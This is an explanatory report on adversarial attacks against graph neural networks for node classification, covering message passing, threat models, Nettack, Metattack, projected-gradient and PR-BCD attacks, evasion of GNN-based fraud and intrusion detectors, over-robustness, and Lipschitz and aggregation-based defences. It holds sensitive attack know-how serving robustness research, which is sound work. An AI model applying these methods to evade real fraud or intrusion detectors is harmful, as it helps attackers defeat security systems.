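# Adversarial changes to edges and node features in graph neural networks, and whether Lipschitz control defends against them

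## How graph neural networks classify nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a network, made up of nodes, edges that join some of them, and a list of numbers, called features, describing each node. Some GNNs make predictions about whole networks or pairs of nodes, but this report concerns those that classify single nodes, for instance by assigning a topic to a paper or a category to a product. These models combine information about a node with information about its neighbours. This often improves accuracy considerably, but it also lets someone change the prediction for a node they do not control by adding a few edges or editing the features of a few other nodes. One proposed defence limits the model's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. The limit provides different guarantees for changes to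 features and changes to edges.

### The graph, the features and the labels

Much of the research uses citation networks, in which each node is a paper and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Most studies ignore the direction of the citation. For n papers, the adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 where two papers share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per paper. In the older datasets, each column of X stands for a word, so a row records which words the paper contains. A few papers are labeled with their topic, and the model predicts the topics of the rest. Researchers call this task semi-supervised node classification.

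*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) compares its model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), with a baseline that ignores the edges and classifies papers by their words alone. With 20 labelled papers per topic on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers on seven topics, the baseline classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5%. The gap was about as wide on Citeseer (46.5% against 70.3%) and much narrower on PubMed (71.4% against 79.0%). With so few labels, a large part of the accuracy can come from the edges, and an attacker who changes edges puts that part at risk.

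### Message passing

Nearly all current GNNs work by message passing. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form. For every node, each layer aggregates the neighbours' current vectors into one vector and combines the result with the node's own. The first layer starts from the features in X. After k layers, a node's vector depends on everything within k steps of it in the graph.

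In a GCN both operations happen in one matrix product. Write H for the matrix whose rows are the nodes' current vectors, W for a matrix of weights that the model learns, and σ for a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Then one layer computes

Â = D̂^(-1/2) (A + I) D̂^(-1/2)

H′ = σ(Â H W)

Adding the identity matrix I gives each node an edge to itself, so that its own vector is included in the sum. D̂ is a diagonal matrix holding each node's number of edges, including the self-edge. Multiplying by the propagation matrix Â replaces each row of H with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Two connected nodes with edge counts d̂ᵢ and d̂ⱼ enter each other's sums with weight 1/√(d̂ᵢ d̂ⱼ), so a neighbour with many edges counts for less than one with few. Describing the GCN as taking the mean of the neighbours is therefore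 only approximately correct.

A graph of three papers illustrates the arithmetic. Paper a has edges to b and c, and there are no other edges. Counting self-edges, a has three edges and b and c have two each, so a's new vector is the sum of its own vector weighted by 1/3 and each neighbour's weighted by 1/√6, about 0.41. Suppose a single feature records whether the word "neuron" occurs, and that it occurs in b and c but not in a. After propagation, a's value is 0 + 0.41 + 0.41, or about 0.82, so a now resembles a paper on neurons because of its neighbours' features.

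Kipf and Welling settled on this form of Â partly for numerical reasons. The simpler matrix I + D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2), where D counts edges without the self-edge, can double a signal each time it is applied, and a deep stack of layers then becomes unstable. Their standard classifier stacks only two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

For Cora, W₀ is 1,433 by 16 and W₁ is 16 by 7, which makes about 23,000 weights. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the classification error on the labelled papers. In Kipf and Welling's tests, accuracy was highest with two or three layers, so the prediction for a paper usually depends on papers up to two edges away, and occasionally up to three.

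The GCN applies the same weights to a node and to its neighbours. GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, keeps the two apart. With mean aggregation its layer is

H′ = σ(H W₁ + D⁻¹A H W₂)

Here the propagation matrix D⁻¹A takes the plain average of the neighbours' vectors, excluding the node's own. W₁ acts on the node's own vector and W₂ on that average. Hamilton and colleagues write the layer equivalently as one weight matrix applied to the two vectors concatenated. In the three-paper graph, GraphSAGE receives two separate numbers for paper a, its own 0 and its neighbours' average of 1, and can learn how much weight to give each. The original algorithm also rescales every node's vector to length 1 after each layer. To reduce computation on large graphs, it averages over a random sample of neighbours, up to 25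 in one layer and 10 in the other, though many later implementations use all of them.

How much the separate weights help depends on the data. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) compares both models on several large graphs. On a citation network they scored about the same, 71.7% for the GCN and 71.5% for GraphSAGE. On a protein network, where the task is to predict each protein's function, GraphSAGE scored 77.7 and the GCN 72.5, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The GCN hardly improved on a network without message passing, which scored 72.0. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the node's own information matters a great deal in that dataset and that the GCN blurs it.

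Two other architectures come up often in the robustness literature. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues sums the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, so that hᵢ′ = MLP((1 + ε)hᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ), where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and ε is a fixed or learned number. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the GAT, which computes hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ). The weights αᵢⱼ depend, through a learned function, on the vectors at both ends of the edge, and they sum to 1 over the node and its neighbours.

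### Logits and margin

The last layer of a classifier leaves out σ and produces one score per class for every node, called a logit. The softmax function turns a node's logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For example, if a paper belongs to the first of three topics and its logits are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.5, the margin is 0.6 and the prediction is correct. A change to the graph that lowers the first logit by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3 brings the margin to zero, and any larger change in the same direction flips the prediction. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin on the model's output probabilities, which in this example gives 0.61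 − 0.34, or roughly 0.28. The two versions always have the same sign but differ in size, so the size of a margin is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps most obviously when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, which is called homophily. The opposite is heterophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures homophily by the edge homophily ratio h, the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. If 8 of a graph's 10 edges join papers on the same topic, h is 0.8.

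*Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) describes a common convention that a graph is highly homophilous if its homophily is about 0.5 or higher. That is far above chance in a graph with seven equally large classes, where only about one in seven randomly drawn edges would join nodes of the same class.

A single ratio for the whole graph can misrepresent individual nodes. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines a local ratio, the share of a node's edges that lead to nodes of the same class, and finds that it varies widely within many real graphs. A survey article that cites work from four fields may have a local ratio near 0.25 in a network where most papers are near 1. An attacker can also lower a paper's local ratio by connecting it to papers on other topics.

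### Transductive and inductive learning

In Kipf and Welling's experiments, the training graph already includes the test papers, with their words and citations but not their topics. This is transductive learning, in which the model labels the remaining nodes of a graph it was trained on. In inductive learning, the trained model labels nodes that were absent from training, sometimes in entirely new graphs. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this case, with services in mind such as Reddit, where new posts arrive all the time. One of their tests uses protein networks from different human tissues. Veličković and colleagues use the same data, with 20 networks for training, two for validation and two unseen networks for testing.

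Veličković and colleagues argued that a GCN cannot be applied directly to a graph with a different structure, because its derivation depends on the training graph. That seems too strong for the finished layer, σ(ÂHW), since W is not tied to a particular graph and one can compute a new Â for a new graph. Hamilton and colleagues built an inductive variant of the GCN in much this way. The distinction between transductive and inductive settings still matters for security, because in the transductive setting an attacker who alters a test node before training also alters the data from which the model learns its weights.

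### Spectral norm and Lipschitz constant

The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1 sends (1, −1) to zero but doubles the length of (1, 1) by sending it to (2, 2). It stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 2, even though every entry is 1.

The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to functions that are not linear. Jia and Zhang (2023), in *Promoting Fairness in GNNs*, give the usual definition: it is the smallest number K such that, for all inputs x and y,

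‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

For the function f(x) = max(0, 3x), increasing x from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3, which is 1.5 times the change in x. Increasing x from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 6, a ratio of 3. No pair of inputs gives a larger ratio, so the Lipschitz constant K is 3. For multiplication by a matrix, K is the spectral norm, and for ReLU it is 1. K is hard to find for a whole neural network, so researchers usually compute a Lipschitz bound, a number that K cannot exceed.

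If a GNN's edges are fixed, a feature change of size δ changes the logits by at most Kδ, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the features. A node keeps its predicted class under any such change if its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits, is large enough compared with Kδ. A small K therefore looks like a defence that can be built without knowing which attack will be used.

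### The datasets

Most experiments on attacks and defences use the same few graphs. Kipf and Welling list the sizes of the first three graphs in the table, Hu and colleagues list the size of ogbn-arxiv, and Ngo and colleagues list the sizes of the last two.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
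| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 3,132 | 5 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 3,148 | 5 |

The first four are citation networks. Ngo and colleagues class Cora, Citeseer and PubMed as homophilous and include Chameleon and Squirrel as examples of heterophily.

Results on Cora and Citeseer are weak evidence, although the datasets are convenient because almost any method runs on them. Hu and colleagues report that different GNNs score nearly the same on such small graphs and that researchers do not agree on how to split them into training and test nodes. They also cite an audit by Zou and colleagues, which found that 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% of those in Citeseer leak information between features and labels, and that a further 5% of Citeseer's nodes are duplicates. Cora is also very sparse. Its papers have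 about four neighbours on average, against almost 14 in ogbn-arxiv, so one added edge makes up a larger share of what a typical node receives.

Hu and colleagues built ogbn-arxiv, a dataset of computer science papers on the arXiv preprint server, to be a harder and more realistic benchmark. Models train on papers from 2017 and earlier and are tested on papers from 2019 onwards, because in real use they would classify papers newer than their training data. Each paper's features are an average of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning), so an attacker shifts continuous values rather than inserting or deleting words, which is the natural attack on Cora.

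Results on the same dataset are not always comparable. Kipf and Welling train on 140 of Cora's papers, while Ngo and colleagues train on a random 10%, about 270. Copies of a dataset can also differ, probably because research groups clean the raw citations in different ways. For Citeseer, Ngo and colleagues list the same 3,327 nodes as Kipf and Welling but fewer edges, 3,668. An attacker allowed to change 5% of the edges could therefore make about 237 changes on Kipf and Welling's copy but only 183 on Ngo and colleagues' copy.

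## What an attacker may change, and how attacks are computed

A claim that a GNN is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, when, how much, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Papers on attacks and defences differ on all of these points, so two results for "attacks on Cora" may assume quite different threat models.

### The threat model

An edge attack only adds or removes edges, a feature attack only changes node features, and some attacks combine the two. Research on defences has mostly dealt with edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined seven popular defences and found that only one of the original papers discussed feature changes.

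Attacks also differ in when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters the input of a trained model, while in poisoning, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that poisoning is the more realistic assumption in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are part of the training graph. Evasion fits inductive use, such as a GraphSAGE model with frozen weights that labels new posts as they arrive.

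Some attackers want to change the prediction for a single node, such as their own account, and others want to lower accuracy across the whole test set. For attacks on a single node, Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which change the target's own edges or features, from influencer attacks, in which the attacker controls only other nodes. An image classifier with fixed weights has no equivalent of the influencer attack, because editing one photograph does not affect the prediction for another.

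Attackers also differ in what they know. Ngo and colleagues use the usual three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and therefore trains a surrogate model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, yet many researchers assume it. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that they do so because a successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter limit. For the same reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, whose designers also know the defence.

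The budget is the most the attacker may change. For graphs with binary features, Zügner and colleagues count edge flips and feature flips together, where a flip turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0:

Σᵤ Σᵢ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σᵤ<ᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

Under this rule, inserting one word counts as much toward the budget as adding one citation. The budget is usually a share of the graph's edges for attacks on a whole test set, and is tied to the node's degree (its number of edges) for attacks on a single node. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues allow 5% of all edges for evasion, 2.5% for poisoning, and 100% of the degree for single targets, so an attacker targeting a paper with four neighbours can flip four edges.

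For continuous features, the budget is a norm ball, the set of all X′ with ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε. If we only counted changed entries, an imperceptible shift would use as much of the budget as a huge one. With the Euclidean norm over all entries, k binary flips have size √k, so inserting four words moves X a distance of 2, as does changing a single entry by 2. Another common choice is the maximum norm, which lets every entry change by up to ε.

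### Evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights, f_θ(A, X) for its output, and Φ for the set of graphs within the budget. The attack loss L_atk is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Evasion is then a maximisation with fixed weights:

max L_atk(f_θ(A′, X′)) over (A′, X′) in Φ

In poisoning, the weights depend on the altered graph:

max L_atk(f_θ*(A′, X′)) over (A′, X′) in Φ, where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(A′, X′))

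Poisoning is a two-level optimisation problem, because evaluating a single candidate graph requires training the model on it. A Lipschitz constant belongs to one function with one set of weights, so it applies directly to evasion, where the weights stay fixed. Poisoning changes the weights and hence the function. Training can keep the new function's Lipschitz constant small too, but a function with a small constant can still be wrong.

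Even for evasion, finding the best attack exactly is too hard. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, each a possible edge flip, which gives about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips. Practical attacks are therefore approximate, so the failure of one attack does not prove that a model is safe.

The simplest approximation treats each entry of A as a continuous number and uses the derivative of the loss. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, give the formula behind the fast gradient attack:

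ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) · ΔAᵢⱼ

Here ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 for adding an edge and −1 for removing one. The attacker flips the pair with the most favourable estimate, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. These estimates can be inaccurate because a derivative describes very small changes, whereas flipping an edge changes Aᵢⱼ by a full 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the estimates against the true changes in loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign.

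### Nettack

Nettack, the algorithm of Zügner and colleagues, computes the effect of each flip exactly, but on a simpler model. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the logits are

Â² X W

The attacker trains W on the unaltered graph and then keeps it fixed. For a target node v₀, the attack loss is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the original class, which is the negative of the margin. Nettack evaluates this loss for every permitted edge or feature flip, makes the one with the highest loss, and repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up the budget.

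Feature flips are easy to evaluate. Adding feature i to node u changes the loss by

[Â²]ᵥ₀ᵤ · (Wᵢ,wrong − Wᵢ,right)

where "wrong" is the strongest competing class. In the graph of three papers from the previous section, where a has edges to b and c, the row of Â² for a is about (0.44, 0.34, 0.34). Suppose that a's margin is 0.6 and that some word has weight 1.0 for the wrong topic and −0.5 for the right one. Inserting the word into a lowers the margin by 0.67 and flips the prediction. Inserting it into b lowers the margin by only 0.51, but inserting it into both b and c lowers it by 1.02. An attacker with no access to a can thus change its predicted topic by editing two other papers.

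Edge flips take more work to evaluate, because one flip can alter the whole row of Â². If paper a gains an edge to a fourth paper that had no edges, its row becomes about (0.44, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27). The fourth paper's features now contribute, and those of b and c count for less. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of Â² in constant time, so Nettack can try thousands of flips without repeating the matrix multiplication.

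Two tests decide which flips Nettack permits. They are meant to keep the changes from being noticed. The first concerns the degrees. In many real networks the number of nodes with d edges falls roughly as d^(−α). Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph and for the two sets of degrees pooled, and then asks how much better two separate exponents fit than a shared one:

Λ = −2 · ℓ(shared) + 2 · ℓ(separate)

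where ℓ is the log-likelihood. A flip is allowed only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would tolerate values up to 3.84, so this is a very strict requirement.

The other test concerns words. Nettack may always delete a word, but it may add word i to paper u only if i fits the words already there. To measure the fit, it links any two words that occur together in at least one paper. It then imagines a walker who starts at a random word of the paper and takes one random step along these links. The probability of arriving at i is

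p(i | Sᵤ) = (1/|Sᵤ|) Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ

where the sum runs over Sᵤ, the paper's words. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j occur together somewhere, and dⱼ is the number of words linked to j. The threshold is half the largest probability any word could reach. Without this test, the most frequent changes to papers on neural networks involved words such as "david" and "accomplished". With it, they involved "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

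Zügner and colleagues drew much attention to the problem when they tested Nettack on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges that is related to Cora but not identical to it. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. Each attack could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and they retrained the GCN after each attack. The share of targets it classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML and from 88% to 2% on Citeseer. On Cora-ML, randomly adding edges to papers of other classes left 61% correct, and influencer attacks through five of the target's neighbours left 67%. A version of the gradient method did nearly as well as Nettack here, leaving 3%, despite its poor estimates.

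These figures are weaker evidence about small changes than they seem. A budget of degree plus two lets the attacker give a paper more false neighbours than it has true ones, so a collapse is not very surprising. On the surrogate, though, about three changes to edges and features were enough on average. Ngo and colleagues add that this way of choosing targets, which many later papers copied, leaves out most high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack. In their own tests, with a broader choice of targets and a budget of one change, Nettack and the two projected-gradient attacks described below each changed only about 30% of the GCN's correct predictions on Cora.

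### Metattack

Nettack chooses its flips using fixed weights and relies on the damage persisting after the real model is trained. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an attack that takes this training into account. The attack, which others now call Metattack, aims to reduce accuracy over the whole test set. Its grey-box attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels.

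1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as stand-in labels for the unlabelled nodes, whose true labels the attacker does not know.
2. Starting from new random weights, train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compute how the loss on the stand-in labels, after training, would change with each entry of A. This derivative is the meta-gradient.
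4. Reverse its sign for pairs that already share an edge, since the only possible change there is a removal. Flip the pair with the highest score that passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget is used up.

Step 3 is the expensive one. Each training step with learning rate α computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ L_train(f_θₜ(A))

so the weights depend on A, and the dependence builds up from step to step:

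dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α · d/dA [∇_θ L_train(f_θₜ(A))]

After T steps, the meta-gradient is

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, which is all that an evasion attack needs. The second term is the edge's effect on the predictions through the weights. To compute the second term, the attacker must keep the entire training run in memory and take second derivatives.

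The second term matters far more than the first. With 5% of the edges changed, about 399 flips on Cora-ML, the full method raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. An attack that dropped the second term raised it to only 17.2%. Approximations that need less computation, which add up gradients along the training run but treat the weights at each step as fixed, raised it to about 21% or 22%. On Citeseer, the full attack raised the error rate from 28.5% to 34.6%, and the GCN then did worse than a classifier that ignored the edges.

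Metattack's effect of eight percentage points is hardly comparable with Nettack's larger effect, because Metattack was allowed about one flip for every six test papers, while Nettack was allowed several for each target.

In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and tested each on both graphs. The GCN trained on the clean graph classified 85% of the papers correctly on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. The GCN trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph. The altered edges therefore reduced accuracy almost entirely through their effect on training. If Metattack's edges do little harm to an already trained model, that is very weak evidence that the model resists evasion.

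About 80% of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML were additions, and most of these joined papers on different topics. That pattern alone does not explain the attack's strength. A baseline that randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them raised the error only to 18.0%, even with access to every true label.

### Projected gradient descent

Nettack and Metattack are both greedy because they settle on one flip before considering the next. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that this is practical, since one run with a large budget also provides the attacks for all smaller budgets. But they find greedy attacks relatively weak. An early flip may prove a poor choice once others are in place.

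*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen et al., 2019) proposed optimising all the flips at once. The method assigns every pair of nodes a number sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability of flipping that pair. During the optimisation the graph has fractional edges, with A′ᵢⱼ equal to sᵢⱼ where there was no edge and 1 − sᵢⱼ where there was one. The GNN can still process this graph, and its output varies smoothly with s. Each iteration moves s a short way in the direction that makes the predictions worse, then projects it back into the budget.

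The projection subtracts the same amount μ from every entry and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with μ chosen so that the clipped entries sum to the budget. Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step produces (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), which sums to 1.6. With μ = 0.25, the first two entries become 0.65 and 0.35, the third is clipped to 0, and the total is 1.

The attacker finally needs a real graph, so the method draws several random sets of flips according to these probabilities. In the example, about 23% of the draws would flip both of the first two pairs and exceed the budget. The method discards such draws and keeps the most damaging of the rest. The attack can lose some strength in this step because the optimisation used fractional edges, which no real graph contains.

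For models that are retrained after the attack, Xu and colleagues suggested alternating between updating s to increase the loss and updating the weights to reduce it. In tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, this was weaker than computing an evasion attack and training a new model on the attacked graph. They got better poisoning attacks by using Metattack's meta-gradients in projected gradient descent.

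### Scaling up with PR-BCD

Projected gradient descent needs a number for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacking PubMed, which has about 194 million pairs, takes around 20 GB of memory. The paper instead proposes projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of b pairs at a time.

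All probabilities in the block start at zero. In each round, PR-BCD makes a gradient step and a projection like those above, but only for the pairs in the block. It then keeps the pairs with positive probabilities and replaces the others with newly drawn ones. If more than half of the pairs have positive probabilities, it keeps only the most probable half. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining probabilities and samples a graph from them. The additional memory grows with b rather than with the square of the number of nodes. Most pairs in a large graph never enter the block, but on small graphs the attack was about as strong as the version that covers all pairs. Geisler and colleagues attacked whole test sets on graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes and, with an extension for a more scalable GNN, single nodes in a graph of 111 million.

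Geisler and colleagues also found a flaw in the loss that most earlier attacks on whole test sets had used. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is highest for nodes that the model already misclassifies, so an attack that maximises it spends much of its budget on them. With two classes and a logit margin m, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 for a node on the decision boundary and 0.95 for one misclassified with a margin of −3. They found that ignoring misclassified nodes helped greedy attacks a lot but projected gradient descent hardly at all, probably because nodes kept drifting back across the boundary.

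The proposed solution was the loss tanh(−m), where m is a node's classification margin. The size of its gradient is 1 at the decision boundary and about 0.01 at margins of 3 and −3, so the attack concentrates on nodes that it can still flip and pushes them a safe distance past the boundary. The new losses could double an attack's strength at the same budget, so robustness figures from older global attacks are probably too optimistic.

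PR-BCD was designed for evasion, but *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* notes that it can also be used for poisoning. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) does this by computing meta-gradients for the block, which makes poisoning attacks feasible on larger graphs.

### Attacks on continuous features

When the features are continuous and the edges stay fixed, the difficulties with discrete flips disappear. The output of the GNN already varies continuously with X, and the attacker can follow the gradient directly. Let D = X′ − X be the change so far, starting at zero. Each iteration computes the gradient G of the attack loss at X + D, sets the rows of nodes outside the attacker's control to zero, and takes a step:

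D ← D + ηG

where η is the step size. If D is now longer than ε, multiplying it by ε/‖D‖ brings it back to the edge of the ball. Under the maximum norm, the step uses only the sign of each entry of G, and clipping every entry of D to the range from −ε to ε replaces the rescaling. A single step of this kind with η = ε is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for images.

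For Nettack's linear surrogate no iteration is necessary. With the Euclidean norm, the largest reduction in the margin between two given classes is

ε · ‖[Â²]ᵥ₀‖₂ · ‖w_wrong − w_right‖₂

where [Â²]ᵥ₀ is the target's row of Â² and the two w's are the columns of W for the two classes. In the three-paper graph the row has length 0.65. If the difference between the columns has length 2, closing a margin of 0.6 takes ε of about 0.46. An attacker who controls only b can use just b's entry of 0.34 and needs about 0.88. In a real GCN the ReLU makes the gradient change from place to place, so the attack needs many small steps and may still miss the worst change.

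### Which changes are realistic

Most of these algorithms allow many changes that a real attacker could not make. Metattack and projected gradient descent can add or remove an edge between any two nodes, which could mean inserting citations between strangers' papers or deleting other people's friendships. Geisler and colleagues defend such tests as a way of measuring worst-case noise, which is reasonable for comparing models. Nettack can be more realistic because it accepts a list of nodes under the attacker's control and permits only changes that involve at least one of them.

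Fraud detection is the usual example. Zügner and colleagues describe a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change the classification of an account they do not control. Dang and colleagues imagine one who makes transactions with highly trusted accounts to look legitimate. In another of their scenarios, links to a mixture of honest and fraudulent users lower a fraud score from 99% to 60%, which no longer triggers an automatic response. These are illustrations, not experiments, but they suggest that edges are easier to add than to remove. Anyone can send a payment or a friend request, although the other side may have to accept it. Past transactions usually stay in the bank's records.

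In citation networks, authors similarly choose which papers they cite but not which papers cite them. In most experiments, however, the edges are undirected, so a new paper that cites an old one also becomes the old one's neighbour and can influence its classification.

The most concrete evidence comes from computer security. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector whose graph has network endpoints as nodes and traffic records as edges. The detector, a variant of GraphSAGE, classifies edges as benign or malicious, so the results do not carry over directly to node classification. The attacker has taken over a machine inside a company's network and can open connections from it. Other equipment records the traffic and builds the graph, so the attacker cannot edit features directly or delete edges.

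The tests added up to 20 harmless-looking connections to random machines, and in nearly every test these did the most damage. The undefended detector found all of the Menti botnet's traffic on clean data, but only 2.7% on average under this attack. Training on similarly altered traffic raised that to 92.6%. Adding enough malicious connections often helped the detector, because they formed a recognisable pattern. The third option, adding new machines, had an effect only when more than 100 were added. Node injection can also be used as a poisoning attack on node classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to choose the edges and labels of fake nodes.

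Attackers can realistically change features too, but they can seldom choose the values freely. An intruder can alter the duration or size of a connection, as long as the connection still serves its purpose. Galli and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which GNN-based detectors withstood such changes fairly well. An author can rewrite an abstract, which changes the averaged word embeddings used as features in ogbn-arxiv. However, a norm ball also contains many vectors that no abstract would produce. A guarantee for the whole ball therefore covers more than necessary, and an attack inside the ball may be impossible to carry out in practice.

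### Over-robustness and the choice of budget

Every attack described so far counts a changed prediction as a success, which assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same. With an image, a person can check this by looking. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), by Gosch and co-authors, argues that the assumption can fail for graphs, because enough edge changes may alter a node's true class. Nettack's tests do not rule this out, because they check whether the graph still looks ordinary, not whether the node still belongs to its class. Gosch and co-authors compare the model with a reference classifier that stands for the correct answer. They call the model over-robust if its prediction stays the same after the reference classifier's answer has changed.

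This can happen after only a few flips. Suppose there are two equally common topics, and papers on the same topic are four times as likely to share an edge as papers on different topics. Each neighbour on topic 1 then multiplies the odds in favour of topic 1 by four, and each neighbour on topic 2 divides them by four. If a paper's words give no evidence of its topic and it has three neighbours on topic 1, the odds are 64 to 1 for topic 1. After an attacker adds four edges to papers on topic 2, the odds are 4 to 1 for topic 2. Nettack's budget for this paper would be five flips, which is enough to change the best possible classifier's answer. A "robust" model that kept its original answer would also ignore four genuine citations.

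Forged citations do not change what a paper is about, and a fraudster with trusted contacts is still a fraudster, so in such cases the altered prediction is a mistake. But the model's only input is the altered graph. Unless the features or some other evidence reveal the forgery, the model cannot resist four false edges without also disregarding four true ones. If the paper's words alone favoured topic 1 by 1,000 to 1, the odds after the same attack would still be 250 to 1, and the evidence would not justify a changed prediction. The objection is therefore strongest where the features are uninformative and the budget is large compared with the node's degree.

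For edge attacks, this is a reason to set each node's budget in proportion to its degree and well below its number of true neighbours. A budget of degree plus two exceeds that number for every node. Under a global budget of 5% with no limit per node, the attacker can concentrate the changes on papers with one or two citations and replace their neighbourhoods completely. Even a single flip is a large change for a paper with one neighbour. Results at several budgets are more informative than a result at one, because failures at the smallest budgets are the hardest to explain by the size of the change. The same reasoning applies to features, since replacing enough of a paper's words changes its topic.

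This objection applies to Lipschitz control. A model that assigns every paper to the same topic has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no attack can change its predictions, whatever the budget.

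## Why GCN and GraphSAGE are vulnerable

An attacker can often flip a node's prediction by changing one or two edges, mainly because of how message passing combines neighbours. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) traced the GCN's weakness to its local aggregation, and *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) argued that aggregation adds a weak point beyond those of ordinary neural networks. The GCN aggregates with a weighted average and GraphSAGE usually with a plain one, so a single unusual value can shift either average a long way.

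### Averages and outliers

Statisticians measure how well a summary such as the mean withstands bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted values that can push the result arbitrarily far from its original value. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies this measure to aggregation. If a node averages n values, counting its own, an attacker can move the average any distance by adding one sufficiently extreme value. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. The median's is 1/2, because the attacker must add n values to have the same effect. Adding −1,000 to the values 1, 1 and 1 moves the mean to about −249 and leaves the median at 1.

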